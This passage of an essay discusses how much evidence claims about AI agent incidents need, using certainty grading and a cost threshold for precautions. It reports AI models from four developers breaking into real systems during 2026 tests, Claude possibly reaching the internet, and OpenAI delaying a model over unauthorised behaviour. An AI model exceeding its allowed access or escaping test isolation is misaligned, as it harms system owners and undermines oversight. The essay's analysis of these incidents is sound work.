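| AI agents exceeded their limits more often after June 2026 than before | Equally thorough counts by event date, backed by a source that publicity could not affect |
| AI agents *probably* exceeded their limits more often after June 2026 | Two sources with different biases that agree, with some weaknesses in each |
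| AI agents *may* have exceeded their limits more often after June 2026, but the evidence is very uncertain | More disclosures, with unequal searches and uncertain event dates |

The public evidence supports only the last version. A claim about the rate per session would be even weaker, because the companies have not published comparable session counts for the two periods. But the claim that "models from four developers broke into real systems during tests in 2026" needs no qualifier, because the developers admitted it against their own interest and the contractor confirmed it.

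### How much proof a decision needs

GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the danger is great and the treatment carries little risk. The same reasoning applies to precautions against AI failures. If a precaution costs C and prevents a fraction e of a loss L, it is worth taking on average when the probability p of that loss satisfies:

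p > C / (e × L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company can check for $10,000 whether its test network is isolated, and the check would prevent 90% of a $5 million loss. The check is worth doing if the chance of that loss is above about 0.2%. If withholding a product costs $50 million and would prevent half of a $200 million loss, the chance of that loss has to exceed 50% for withholding to be worthwhile. A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high when outsiders bear the harm.

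Anthropic acted on a weak signal in July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it identified the three breaches the next day. Delaying tests by a few days would have done little harm even if the suspicion had proved false. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler judged that the first two companies' disclosures showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical", which is reason enough for customers to check what an agent can reach.

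A decision about a single model needs good evidence about that model, but it does not need evidence about a trend. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had safety concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour. The decision did not depend on whether such behaviour was spreading across the industry.

A public claim about causes or trends needs stronger support, because other people will act on it and a later correction may not reach them. After several large American organisations had technical failures in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact of his thought superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The contact's suspicion might have justified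 searching the logs, but it didn't justify raising the possibility on national television.

A claim can also come to sound better supported when others repeat it. Within four days, the *Guardian* was calling AIID's informal blog post on deepfake fraud a "study". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, whose authors include AIID's founder, treats the episode as a sign of public demand for such judgements and of the responsibility to get them right.

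The paper proposes that expert panels declare which phase a type of incident has reached, using incident data and their own knowledge. Each phase has matching policy responses, from early-warning monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits. It argues that governments cannot wait for perfect data, just as they could not during the COVID-19 pandemic. But even its "rapid expansion" phase requires incidents to rise faster than use, so a panel would need some evidence of how fast use is growing before declaring that phase for deepfakes or AI agents.

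The blog post gave a bank enough reason to phone customers back before approving unusual transfers, but it was a poor basis for a headline about the scale of fraud. The word "study" implied systematic measurement, which an informal post does not provide. The newspaper could have reported that editors of an incident database believed deepfake fraud had become routine.
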